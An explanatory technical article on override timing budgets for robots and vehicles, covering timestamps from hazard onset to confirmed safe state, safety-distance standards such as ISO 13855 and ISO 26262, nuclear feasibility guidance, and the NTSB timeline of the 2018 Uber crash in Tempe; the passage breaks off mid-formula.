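# Override timing budgets for robots and vehicles: measuring the time from hazard onset to a confirmed safe state

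## The chain from hazard to safe state, and what a timing budget is

An override timing budget sets how long a person or a safety system may take to make a dangerous machine safe, and divides that time among the steps required. Engineers need such budgets for industrial robots, automated cars and other machines that can hurt someone within seconds. The total time depends on how fast the machine is moving, how far it is from anyone at risk and how hard it can brake. The division depends on the steps, which include more than pressing a stop button.

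Suppose a warehouse robot is carrying a loaded shelf down an aisle when a worker steps out from between two racks, facing the other way. The robot's planning software mistakes the worker for part of the rack, so the robot keeps going. A ceiling camera system detects the worker and sounds an alarm at a supervisor's desk. The supervisor looks up, works out which of a dozen robots is the problem, and presses its stop button. The button sends a radio message to the robot's controller, which checks the message and drops the planned route. The brakes engage and the robot slows to a halt. The worker is safe once the robot has stood still long enough to rule out another lurch. Pressing the button, which is what most people picture as an emergency stop, comes about halfway through this sequence.

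### Eight timestamps, seven stages

Each event in that story can have a time attached to it.

| Timestamp | Event | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| t0 | Hazard onset: the moment, under a stated rule, from which harm will follow unless something changes | The worker steps into the robot's path |
| t1 | Detection: a sensor, a program or a person registers the hazard | The camera system flags the worker |
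| t2 | Alert: a signal reaches the operator | The alarm sounds at the desk |
| t3 | Operator awareness: the operator understands the situation well enough to choose the right action | The supervisor knows which robot has to stop |
| t4 | Operator input | The supervisor presses the button |
| t5 | Controller acceptance: the controller stops following its own plan and acts on the override | The robot drops its route |
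| t6 | Commanded change in motion achieved | The wheels stop |
| t7 | Confirmed safe state: measurement shows that the machine reached a safe state and held it for a stated time | The robot has stood still for 0.3 seconds |

A stage is the interval between two consecutive timestamps, so eight timestamps give seven stages. The last two columns of the next table give invented times, in seconds, for two drills with the warehouse robot.

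| Stage | Interval | Drill A | Drill B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | t0 to t1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Alerting | t1 to t2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Understanding | t2 to t3 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Operator action | t3 to t4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Transmission and acceptance | t4 to t5 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Actuator response | t5 to t6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Confirmation | t6 to t7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | t0 to t7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The stop command travels to the robot between t4 and t5. It is sent when the supervisor presses the button, and it may arrive some time before the controller acts on it. The log should also record the arrival, so that this stage can be split in two, because a slow radio link and a slow controller need different repairs.

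The timestamp t3 is hard to measure because it marks when a person understands the situation. Logs record button presses and encoders record stopped wheels, but testers have to infer understanding from something they can observe. t3 is still worth including, because a supervisor's half-second reaction doesn't help if they press the wrong robot's button.

Strict start and end points matter because existing terms are loosely defined. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on drivers taking over from automated cars and found that researchers use "takeover time", "reaction time" and "response time" inconsistently. What one study calls takeover time, another calls takeover reaction time. Even the ISO definition, from the takeover request until "the start of manual driving", can be read in two ways. Some researchers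 end the measurement when the driver's hands return to the wheel, others at the first conscious steering or braking. The review uses conscious input, so its takeover time runs from t2 to t4 and covers two of the seven stages.

### Time available, time required and margin

Three quantities decide whether the override works.

- *Time available* runs from hazard onset to the last moment at which reaching a safe state still prevents the harm. Call that last moment the deadline, D. Time available is D − t0.
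- *Time required* is what the whole chain takes, t7 − t0.
- *Margin* is time available minus time required.

Engineers calculate the time available from the worker's position and the robot's speed. Suppose it is 2.4 seconds. Both drills took 2.8 seconds, so both have a margin of −0.4 seconds. The wheels stopped at 2.5 seconds, which was 0.1 seconds too late.

If the time available had been 2.6 seconds, the robot would have stopped before touching anyone, but the margin would still have been negative because confirmation ended at 2.8 seconds. The margin is deliberately this strict because at t6 nobody yet knows whether the robot will stay stopped.

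Written out, the margin is (D − t0) − (t7 − t0), which is just D − t7. Hazard onset cancels. If two engineers disagree about when the hazard began but agree on the deadline as a point on the clock, they will report different detection times and different totals, and the same margin. A mistake about the deadline goes straight into the margin. (The cancellation fails if the engineers calculate the time available as a duration and then count it forward from t0, since any error in t0 then moves the deadline too.)

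A timing budget divides the available time into a limit for each stage and a reserve. The limits must add up to no more than the available time. Stage times vary from run to run, so combining them takes more than adding their averages.

Nuclear safety analysts already make this comparison for human operators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has guidelines for judging whether a control room crew could carry out a given action during a plant fire. Their timeline has four elements: the delay before a cue appears, the time the crew needs to detect, diagnose and decide, the time to carry out the response (including walking to the equipment and putting on protective gear), and the total time until the action would no longer help. An action counts as feasible only if the time available after the cue reaches the operators exceeds the time they require. Otherwise, the analyst sets the probability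 of human failure to 1 or leaves the action out of the risk model. The guidelines also call for collecting a range of crew times in addition to the average, especially when the time available is close to the time required, because a small change in the estimate can then make a feasible action infeasible.

The deadline in such work can come from simulation. In an analysis of a two-loop pressurized water reactor, the NRC describes using a computer model of the plant to find the latest time an operator could act and still meet the safety criteria in accidents such as a loss of feedwater or coolant. Operators had more time than they needed, and the NRC treats the difference as additional time for the action. Shalabi, in *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents*, calls this kind of difference the "time margin".

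### The automatic path and the human path

The warehouse does not strictly need the supervisor if the robot has its own safety scanner and a circuit that can overrule the planner. The signal can then go directly from detection to the controller. This automatic path runs from t1 to t5 and skips t2, t3 and t4, while the human path goes through the supervisor. The automatic path takes 1.1 seconds, assuming 0.2 seconds for detection, 0.1 for the signal to take effect, and the same braking and confirmation times as in the drills. That leaves 1.3 seconds to spare in an aisle that allows 2.4.

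The automatic path is much faster than a human supervisor, but it only works for hazards that its detector recognises. The hazard in the aisle began when the software misclassified a person as a rack. A supervisor can notice hazards that no one thought to program for.

Designers often specify both. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) reproduces a requirement under which a robot that exceeds its operational safety threshold must take protective action, such as an avoidance maneuver or a protective stop, "or request that the operator safely take control". This wording does not specify when each path applies or how long either may take. The nuclear industry uses time to make that choice. GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, lists a standard for light water reactors with minimum response times that help determine whether an operator may perform a safety action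 or an automatic system must.

The two paths can also run at the same time. In the takeover sequence that Liang and colleagues describe, the car asks the driver to take over and meanwhile performs fallback actions such as slowing down. Slowing down usually moves the deadline later, which gives the driver more time. Each path needs its own timestamps, because a machine stops by whichever path its controller accepts first. If that is the automatic path in every drill, the drills don't show whether the human path would have been quick enough by itself.

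In *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that run on learned models, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) argue that human takeover needs a bounded handover delay, and that a robot needs a safe waiting behaviour whenever the delay exceeds the remaining safety margin. They add that an alert alone does not establish safety. Stopping is not always a safe waiting behaviour, because a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over.

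### The automotive precedent

Car makers have worked with budgets of this kind under ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Its central quantity is the fault tolerant time interval (FTTI). *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the 2018 definition of FTTI as the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. The definition assumes that no protection activates, a condition stated explicitly in *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020), which borrows the scheme for networked devices.

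Two shorter intervals have to fit inside the FTTI. As Mauser and Wagner (2024), in *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures*, set out the rule, the fault detection time interval covers noticing and qualifying the fault, and the fault reaction time interval covers entering the safe state. Their sum is the fault handling time interval:

fault detection time + fault reaction time = fault handling time < FTTI

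Tordeux, Julitz and colleagues (2024), in *System Reliability Engineering in the Age of Industry 4.0*, give the example of a braking system with a tolerance interval of 160 milliseconds. In another example, a car that loses its steering function must detect the failure within 30 milliseconds and switch to a backup control unit within 100 milliseconds. Their "fault reaction time" includes detection, whereas Mauser and Wagner count reaction from the end of detection. If a supplier and a car maker define the term differently, each could meet a limit on paper while their figures differ by the whole detection time.

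The inequality has the same form as "time required must be less than time available", but the end points differ. The FTTI starts at a fault and ends when a hazardous event becomes possible, which can be well before anyone gets hurt. A car that swerves uncommanded in traffic, for example, is a hazardous event even if it hits nothing. This end point makes the limit cautious, but it is hard to determine. Jones and colleagues write that engineers can record when a fault occurred, but that current practice for timing the onset of the hazardous event relies on subjective judgement. Any error in that timing becomes an error in the deadline and does not cancel. Dividing the interval is also difficult. ISO 26262 calls for an appropriate partitioning of the FTTI, but *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) notes that the standard offers very little guidance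 on how to do it.

The scheme has two larger gaps for anyone planning an override. The first is that it does not cover hazards that arise without a fault. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) covers hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour and explicitly excludes nominal performance. In the aisle, every component of the robot may have worked to specification, including the software that mistook a person for a rack. Without a fault, there is no moment at which to start the FTTI. The standard's definition of a safe state is limited in the same way, since it describes an operating mode "in case of a failure". *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) proposes a more general definition, and cites an earlier argument by Reschka and Maurer that an automated vehicle must maintain a safe state even when no fault has occurred. Starting the clock at hazard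 onset avoids the problem because onset is defined by the danger, whatever its cause.

The other gap is the operator. ISO 26262 accounts for people through a rating called controllability, which reflects whether those involved can act to control the outcome of a hazard. Engineers assign the rating when they classify the hazard. It is a judgement about people in general and doesn't measure when a particular driver acts. Sometimes the measurement ends before the driver has properly begun to respond. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) lists the successful transfer of control to the driver as one example of a safe state in a partially automated car. That is a sensible endpoint for timing the electronics, but the driver still has to avoid the hazard.

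### Why one stopwatch figure is not enough

Drills A and B both took 2.8 seconds, but the total hides different delays. In drill A, the supervisor needed 1.2 seconds to work out which robot was in trouble, so the remedy is a better alarm, perhaps one that names the robot. In drill B, the supervisor needed only 0.6 seconds, but the command then took 0.7 seconds to reach the controller. A better alarm could bring that total under the limit without fixing the slow link, and a tired supervisor could then push it back over.

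Published robot trials do report single figures for handovers. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), an operator takes over a bolt-tightening robot through a haptic device, a hand control that lets the operator feel the forces the robot meets. Across 20 trials, the time from stopping the robot to effective manual engagement was 3 to 10 seconds. The study uses this range to measure how much working time a handover takes, and it works well for that. As a safety figure, it would leave the seven-second difference between the fastest and slowest trials unexplained. The slow trials might be due to the operator struggling to take hold of the device or the software switching modes slowly, and the remedy depends on which. The measurement also starts when the robot is stopped, so it excludes the time needed to notice a hazard and decide to stop.

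## How the time available is calculated

The 2.4 seconds available in the warehouse aisle depend on the robot's speed, its distance from the worker and how hard it can brake. In this example, the robot is travelling at 2 m/s when the worker steps out 4.3 metres ahead and stands still, and it can decelerate at 4 m/s².

### Latest braking time

Time to collision (TTC) is the distance to an object divided by the closing speed, here 4.3 / 2 = 2.15 seconds. That is when the robot would hit the worker if neither changed speed. By then it is far too late to brake, because the robot needs room to stop. A machine moving at speed v with constant deceleration a travels v²/2a before it stops, which for this robot is 0.5 metres. The brakes must therefore take hold within the first 3.8 metres, or 1.9 seconds. For a distance x:

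latest braking time = (x − v²/2a) / v = TTC − v/2a

So TTC overstates the time left to act by v/2a, which is half the time the machine takes to stop.

If the robot brakes at the last possible moment, it needs another 0.5 seconds to stop and comes to rest at 2.4 seconds, which is the deadline for reaching a safe state. This deadline is later than the TTC because the robot takes longer to cover the same distance while braking. Engineers can budget 1.9 seconds for everything up to the start of braking or 2.4 seconds with braking included, as long as they count the braking exactly once. If the robot must also stand still for 0.3 seconds before the deadline, the controller has to accept the stop command by 1.6 seconds. In drill A it accepted the command at 2.0 seconds, which again gives a margin of −0.4 seconds.

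At car speeds the correction is much larger. Every row below has a TTC of 3 seconds. A car can brake at roughly 8 m/s² on dry asphalt, while 2 m/s² is more typical of packed snow.

| Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) | Deceleration (m/s²) | Latest braking time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 8 | 2.38 |
| 20 | 60 | 8 | 1.75 |
| 30 | 90 | 8 | 1.13 |
| 20 | 60 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 60 | 2 | −2.00 |

A negative value means braking alone can no longer prevent the collision, but braking can still make it less severe. In the last row, braking at once would cut the impact speed from 20 to about 12.6 m/s. Whoever sets an override budget therefore has to state which harm it is meant to prevent.

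The formula also works for a vehicle ahead moving in the same direction at a steady speed, if v is the closing speed. It fails for anything coming towards the machine, because a person or car can still run into it after it has stopped.

### Fixed safeguards

Around a factory press, the person does the approaching and the machine stays in place. The designer can choose how far from the press to put a light curtain (a row of beams that triggers a stop when something interrupts them), and that distance determines how much time the press has to stop. The international standard for this calculation is ISO 13855. Its 2010 edition gives the basic formula as

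S = K × T + C

- S is the minimum distance between the light curtain and the danger zone.
- K is the speed at which a person or hand approaches.
- T is the response time of the whole system. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of the standard, measures it from the triggering of the sensor to the moment the intended risk reduction is achieved.
- C allows for how far a hand can get through the curtain before a beam detects it. For a curtain that can detect objects of diameter d, up to 40 mm, C = 8(d − 14) mm.

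Take a press that needs 0.6 seconds to stop and a curtain with a resolution of 30 mm. C is 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 mm. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives two values for K: 2,000 mm/s for a reaching arm and 1,600 mm/s for walking. The designer starts with the faster one and may switch to the slower if the result exceeds 500 mm, though the final distance must then be at least 500 mm. Here the first pass gives 1,328 mm, so the second applies:

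S = 1,600 × 0.6 + 128 = 1,088 mm

The same formula can be rearranged to give the time available: T = (S − C) / K. If a pillar means the curtain can be only 800 mm from the press, the press has (800 − 128) / 1,600 = 0.42 seconds to stop. The press that takes 0.6 seconds is therefore too slow.

T doesn't include confirmation, so it ends earlier than the time required in an override budget. ISO notes that a machine can achieve the intended risk reduction while parts of it are still moving. A designer who wanted 0.3 seconds of confirmed standstill before anyone could reach the press would have to add 480 mm of distance.

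### What the 2024 edition changed

The 2024 edition keeps K × T and replaces the rest:

S = K × T + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z

The reaching distance, D<sub>DS</sub>, replaces C. It is the largest of three distances, for reaching over, through and under the detection zone. The distance for reaching under is new. Markus Erdorf of the sensor maker Leuze explains in *New guidelines for safer sensor positioning* (Controls, Drives & Automation, 2025) that the old edition only limited the height of the lowest beam to 300 mm, so a hand or arm could easily pass beneath it.

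Z adds distance for factors specific to the application, such as measurement error in a laser scanner or the weakening brakes of a vehicle. For the press, the distance stays at 1,088 mm if reaching through is the worst case and no supplement applies.

DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), an information sheet from the German accident insurers, gives a new formula for the reaching distance with coarser sensors. For a resolution d between 40 and 55 mm, the distance is 12(d − 40) + 208 mm. At 40 mm this equals 208 mm, the same as the older formula gives. Above 55 mm a sensor may miss an arm altogether, so the designer must allow 850 mm for a full arm's length.

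This jump can matter more than the speed of the machine. DGUV calculates the safety distance around a robot monitored by a 3D camera, with a response time of 0.3 seconds and a 50 mm allowance for position error. The distance is 973 mm at a resolution of 55 mm and 1,450 mm at a resolution of 70 mm. The extra 477 mm is about as far as a person walks in 0.3 seconds, so choosing the coarser sensor adds about as much distance as doubling the system's response time.

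### When the person and the robot both move

When a robot and a person share a workspace, engineers use speed and separation monitoring (SSM). The robot continuously compares its distance from the person with a calculated minimum and slows down or stops when the gap gets too small. The formula for this minimum comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots. According to IBF Solutions, ISO has incorporated that specification, including SSM, into ISO 10218-2, the standard for robot applications and robot cells. ISO published the standard's second edition, *Robotics* (2025), in February 2025.

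*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* gives the formula as

S<sub>p</sub> = S<sub>h</sub> + S<sub>r</sub> + S<sub>s</sub> + C + Z<sub>d</sub> + Z<sub>r</sub>

In the example below, a person walks at 1,600 mm/s towards a robot that approaches at 1,000 mm/s. The system reacts in 0.2 seconds and the robot brakes in 0.4 seconds. The total of 0.6 seconds and the allowance for reaching are both the same as for the press.

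| Term | What it covers | Calculation | Distance (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S<sub>h</sub> | The person's movement until the robot has stopped | person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) | 960 |
| S<sub>r</sub> | The robot's movement before it starts to brake | robot's speed × reaction time | 200 |
| S<sub>s</sub> | The robot's movement while braking | robot's speed × stopping time / 2 | 200 |
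| C | How far a body part can intrude before detection | Fixed by the sensor | 128 |
| Z<sub>d</sub> | Uncertainty in the person's position | Fixed by the sensor | 100 |
| Z<sub>r</sub> | Uncertainty in the robot's position | Usually negligible | 0 |
| S<sub>p</sub> | Minimum separation | Sum | 1,588 |

The division by two in the third row assumes constant deceleration, which makes the robot's average speed while braking half its initial speed. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* uses a simplified formula of this kind, with separate terms for reaction and stopping.

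Reaction time appears in two terms, and the person and the robot both move at full speed during it. An extra 0.1 seconds of reaction therefore adds 260 mm to the required distance, compared with 210 mm for an extra 0.1 seconds of braking. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out that the functional safety standards require the distances to account for worst-case software execution times. If a neural network usually finds a person in 50 milliseconds but sometimes takes 200, the engineer has to use 200 in the calculation.

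The framework in that study leaves out S<sub>s</sub> because it is meant mainly to avoid stopping the robot. This omission works as long as slowing down is enough. In the example, a robot that had to stop would need the omitted 200 mm.

If the two are 3 metres apart, the TTC is 3,000 / 2,600 = 1.15 seconds. The stop has to be triggered when the gap shrinks to the minimum of 1,588 mm, which happens after 0.54 seconds. A supervisor would have only about half a second to notice the problem, understand it and press a button, which is why SSM runs on the automatic path.

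The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 extends the standard to moving machines. Pilz describes an added term for how far the hazard moves after the safeguard detects someone. It equals the starting speed times T, minus half the deceleration times the square of the braking time. In the example, this is 600 − 200 = 400 mm, which equals S<sub>r</sub> + S<sub>s</sub>.

Pilz's version of the formula adds a term for a machine that speeds up before it brakes, but it appears to omit the effect of that higher speed on braking. If the robot accelerated at 1,000 mm/s² during the 0.2-second reaction, the printed formula would give 412 mm, whereas calculating the motion step by step gives 508 mm. The term is worth checking against the standard itself before use.

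The same problem arises when a safeguard is fixed but the machine can walk. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) notes that a humanoid may approach a light curtain from the inside, so its speed adds to the person's.

### Hazards without a time to collision

Some hazards don't involve a collision, so the time available can't be calculated as the time until impact. ISO 13855 excludes several of these hazards, including ejected materials, fumes, radiation and anything that falls under gravity. If a robot knocks over a drum of solvent, stopping it immediately may not make anyone safer, because the liquid keeps spreading.

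For such hazards, chemical engineers use *process safety time*, the time from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event if no safety function intervenes. It corresponds to the car makers' fault tolerant time interval, but often lasts minutes or hours. Engineers calculate it from how fast a quantity such as level, pressure or temperature is approaching a limit.

Suppose a faulty controller leaves a valve open and a tank fills at 0.5 m³ per minute. The tank has 10 m³ of free space, so the process safety time is 20 minutes. If the high-level alarm sounds when 6 m³ are left, 8 minutes have passed and the operator has 12. Closing the valve takes another minute, during which the flow falls steadily to zero and 0.25 m³ still gets in. The operator must therefore start closing it within 11.5 minutes of the alarm. The correction is half the closing time, just as the correction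 to TTC is half the stopping time, because both the flow and the speed fall steadily to zero.

The time available is easy to calculate when a tank fills at a steady rate, but harder when the hazard accelerates. In a runaway chemical reaction, heat speeds up the reaction, which releases more heat. An operator who extrapolates from the current rate of temperature rise will overestimate the time left, just as a driver would by assuming that an accelerating car will hold its speed.

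The same approach works for crushing. When a robot arm has pinned someone against a wall, the distance is zero, so TTC is no longer useful, but the rising force can be used instead. If the arm advances at 50 mm/s and each millimetre adds 20 newtons, the force grows by 1,000 newtons per second. With a limit of, for example, 150 newtons, the arm has to stop within 0.15 seconds of contact. Stopping in time may still not be enough for a safe state, because a motionless arm can keep pressing. In that case, the budget has to run until the arm has backed off or released the person.

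### What makes the deadline uncertain

These formulas depend on inputs that change from one run to the next. If the warehouse robot is travelling at 2.2 m/s instead of 2, its latest braking time falls from 1.9 to 1.68 seconds. A 10 percent increase in speed therefore cuts the time to act by 12 percent, because a faster robot arrives sooner and needs more room to stop.

A heavy load or a wet floor can reduce the available deceleration. If it falls from 4 to 2 m/s², the robot needs one second to stop, and the latest braking time drops to 1.65 seconds. The time available rises from 2.4 to 2.65 seconds because a gentler stop ends later, but the time required rises by 0.5 seconds, so drill A's margin worsens from −0.4 to −0.65 seconds. Any change in braking has to be included in both figures, because updating only the time available would make the margin appear to improve.

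A person's movement is harder to predict than a machine's braking. The approach speeds in ISO 13855 cover walking and reaching, but not running, jumping or falling. Someone who ran through the press's light curtain at 4 m/s would cover the 960 mm beyond the 128 mm allowance in 0.24 seconds, while the press was still moving. A worker crossing the aisle may be gone before the robot arrives or may stop halfway, so a calculation that assumes they keep walking can overestimate the time available. The cautious assumption is that the person heads straight for the hazard or stays in its way, whichever leaves less time.

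However, larger detection zones cause more unnecessary stops, and DGUV warns that frequent unwanted stops give workers an incentive to tamper with the safeguard. Its studies found large differences between people. Some kept extra distance from the detection zone, while others accepted triggering it if that did not slow their work much. A deadline based on the worst case for every input at once may therefore leave workers unprotected if they disable the system that enforces it.

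### The nuclear test: feasible and reliable

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, published in 2007 as NUREG-1852, compares the time available with the time required for actions that staff take outside the control room after a fire, such as reopening a valve by hand. It measures time from the cue for the action, so robot engineers who measure from hazard onset have to subtract the time spent on detection and alerting from the time available.

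The guide sets a stricter standard for reliability than for feasibility. One success in three attempts is enough to show that an action is feasible, but a reliable action must succeed dependably with different crews and under varying conditions. A single good drill is therefore not enough to show that an override is reliable.

The gap between the two comes from conditions that a drill leaves out. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists locked doors, stiff handwheels, smoke, breathing apparatus and staff who are on the far side of the plant. It also wants enough time for people to recover from an initial mistake. In the warehouse, the supervisor might be on the phone, or might press the wrong robot's button and have to try again.

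Expert panels that met in 2004 suggested allowing twice the time a crew needs in a demonstration, so a crew that needs ten minutes should have twenty. The panels were part of work on a proposed rule that the regulator later dropped, and the guide presents the factor of two as an illustration rather than a requirement. For a robot, it makes most sense to double only the human stages, since engineers can measure the limits of brakes and radio links separately. In drill A, the supervisor took 1.6 seconds to understand and act. Doubling that raises the total from 2.8 to 4.4 seconds, while the time available is 2.4 seconds.

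The factor may not apply when the times are seconds rather than minutes. The guide already treats tens of minutes as a short time, and warns that a simple pass-or-fail analysis may not be possible for complicated actions on that scale.

It also allows analysts to revisit the deadline. If a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the time available is too short, they may show that a realistic one would be long enough. That is reasonable when the first estimate was excessively pessimistic, but it also makes it easy to adjust the assumptions until the estimate is long enough. A robot team can guard against this by recording the speed, load, floor condition and approach direction used to set the deadline before running the drill.

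## From hazard onset to detection and alert

Recording the inputs before a drill stops a team from adjusting the deadline afterwards. The team also needs to define hazard onset beforehand. Hazard onset cancels out of the margin, but it determines the measured detection time and therefore whether the sensors and software are judged quick enough. Someone who picks the onset while watching the recording can make a slow detector look fast by choosing a frame just before it reacted.

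### Where to start the clock

Suppose a stack of pallets hides the worker in the warehouse aisle from the ceiling camera for the first 0.5 seconds after hazard onset. The next camera frame, 0.1 seconds later, shows the worker, and the software flags a hazard 0.2 seconds after that. The detection time is 0.8 seconds if measured from hazard onset, 0.3 seconds from when the worker comes into view, and 0.2 seconds from the first frame that shows the worker.

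| Clock starts when | Detection time (s) | Delays included |
|---|---|---|
| The worker steps into the robot's path (physical onset) | 0.8 | Blind spot, camera, software |
| The worker comes into view (first moment a sensor or attentive person could perceive the hazard) | 0.3 | Camera, software |
| The camera captures the worker (first sensor return) | 0.2 | Software |

All three figures are correct, so a supplier could truthfully advertise 0.2 seconds for a system that took 0.8. An override budget has to start at physical onset because the robot keeps moving during the half-second when it cannot detect the hazard. The other two events are still worth logging because they help engineers decide whether to move the camera or speed up the software.

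Physical onset needs a rule that two people would apply the same way. For the aisle, onset could be the moment any part of a person enters the strip of floor that the robot's current route will cross in the next five seconds. A tracking system separate from the robot's sensors can time that event, so a blind spot in those sensors doesn't delay the recorded onset.

Simpler rules use distance alone. Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, tested whether models that interpret images and text could warn of collisions in recordings from three sets of robots. An "unsafe" situation began at 0.6 metres from a pedestrian in one dataset, at 0.5 metres from a pedestrian or obstacle in another, and at 0.35 metres from an obstacle in the third. For a robot closing at 1 m/s, choosing 0.35 rather than 0.6 metres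 changes the detection time by a quarter of a second. A fixed distance also ignores speed, so 0.35 metres is enough for a slow robot but too little for one that needs half a metre to stop.

Many hazards have no simple geometric definition, so people have to mark the onset by eye. *PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie et al., 2026), a collection of accident videos for testing AI models, defines onset as the earliest frame at which visual evidence supports an actionable warning. If the frame is ambiguous, the annotators choose a later one to avoid penalising models for reasonable early warnings. An override test should choose an earlier one, because if engineers count the time available forward from onset, a late onset also makes the deadline too late.

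Even with a written definition, people disagree about when a hazard begins. For *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a similar collection for household robots, annotators marked when an action first showed a trajectory toward danger. Their initial marks differed by 1.09 seconds on average, almost half of the 2.4 seconds available in the aisle.

Hazard onset is even harder to identify in traffic, because drivers often respond before anything has clearly gone wrong. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) notes that natural traffic conflicts often lack a clear stimulus from which to start timing, and describes a rule that starts timing when surprising evidence first appears. Under this rule, a car braking on an open road would mark the onset, but one braking at a red light would not, because drivers expect it. This suits studies of driver response, but it makes the onset depend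 on a model of what the driver expected. An override test would also have to specify that model in advance.

### The steps inside the machine

A sensor that samples every 100 milliseconds can take up to 100 milliseconds to record a new hazard, or 50 on average. Combining sensors can add to this delay. *Maxwait* (Paladino, Li and Lee, 2026) describes an emergency braking system with a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) that reports every 50 milliseconds and a radar that reports every 100. When both readings are due, the controller waits up to 50 milliseconds for the slower one, because comparing them helps rule out false alarms. When only the lidar reading is due, it doesn't wait. The system must also start braking within 50 milliseconds, so a full wait could use up all of that time.

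The software then processes the readings, finds objects in them and classifies each one, for example as a pedestrian or vehicle. It predicts each object's path from its class and previous positions, and checks whether that path crosses the machine's own. A single reading often gives an object's position but not its direction of travel, so a newly detected object may have no usable prediction until the next reading.

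Many systems also use a persistence filter, which ignores a hazard until it has appeared in several readings in a row. Suppose a detector takes ten readings a second and wrongly reports a hazard in 1 percent of them. Without a filter, it gives a false alarm about every ten seconds. If the filter requires three hazard readings in a row, and the errors are independent, false alarms come about 28 hours apart. In practice, errors are rarely independent, because a reflection that causes an error in one reading will probably still be there for the next.

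The price of the filter depends on how reliably the detector sees the real hazard. If p is the chance of detecting it in any one reading, the average number of readings needed for three detections in a row is

(1 − p³) / ((1 − p) × p³)

When p is 0.9, the average is 3.7 readings with the filter and 1.1 without it, so the filter adds about a quarter of a second. When p is 0.6, the average is 9.1 readings with the filter and 1.7 without it, so the filter adds about three-quarters of a second. The filter therefore causes the longest delays for hazards that are already harder to detect.

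In the last step, the system checks whether the hazard meets an alert threshold, such as a time to collision below two seconds or an estimated collision probability above 80 percent. A looser threshold gives earlier alerts and more false ones. A useful log records when each of these steps finished.

A system can detect an object without correctly judging whether it is a hazard. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) examined a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, on construction scenes where a vehicle might strike a worker. The model reported a hazard in 263 images where the two were far apart. In 154 of those, its internal signals showed that it had detected the objects and correctly placed them far apart, so better object detection would not have prevented those false alarms. In Tempe, Arizona, the same gap between detection and judgement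 led to the opposite error, a failure to recognise a real hazard in time.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to be ready to take over. The timeline below follows the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), even where press accounts give different figures.

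| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44 | The operator looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the pedestrian. The software classifies her as a vehicle and predicts no path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar detects her. Class: "other". Prediction: stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Class: vehicle. Prediction: stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Class: vehicle. Prediction: moving along the next lane |
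| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | The class switches several times between vehicle and "other" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Class: bicycle. Prediction: stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Class: bicycle. Prediction: moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Class: "other", partly in the car's lane. The software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Class: bicycle, fully in the car's path. Steering around her is no longer possible. The software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
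| About 1 | 43 | The operator looks back at the road |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Suppression ends. An alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator steers, which disengages the automated system |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | The operator brakes |

The radar picked up the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. Detection, in the sense of registering the hazard, therefore came 4.4 seconds after the radar first picked her up.

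Most of the delay arose in classification and path prediction. Whenever the software changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. When the classification stayed the same for long enough, the software assigned her a goal typical of that class, such as travelling along the lane for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane. It could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect people to do this and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

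**The deadline.** The software limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s² and a jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up, of 5 m/s³. Reaching full braking therefore took 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds. With speed v, maximum deceleration a and jerk j, the stopping distance is

v²/2a + va/2j − a³/24j²

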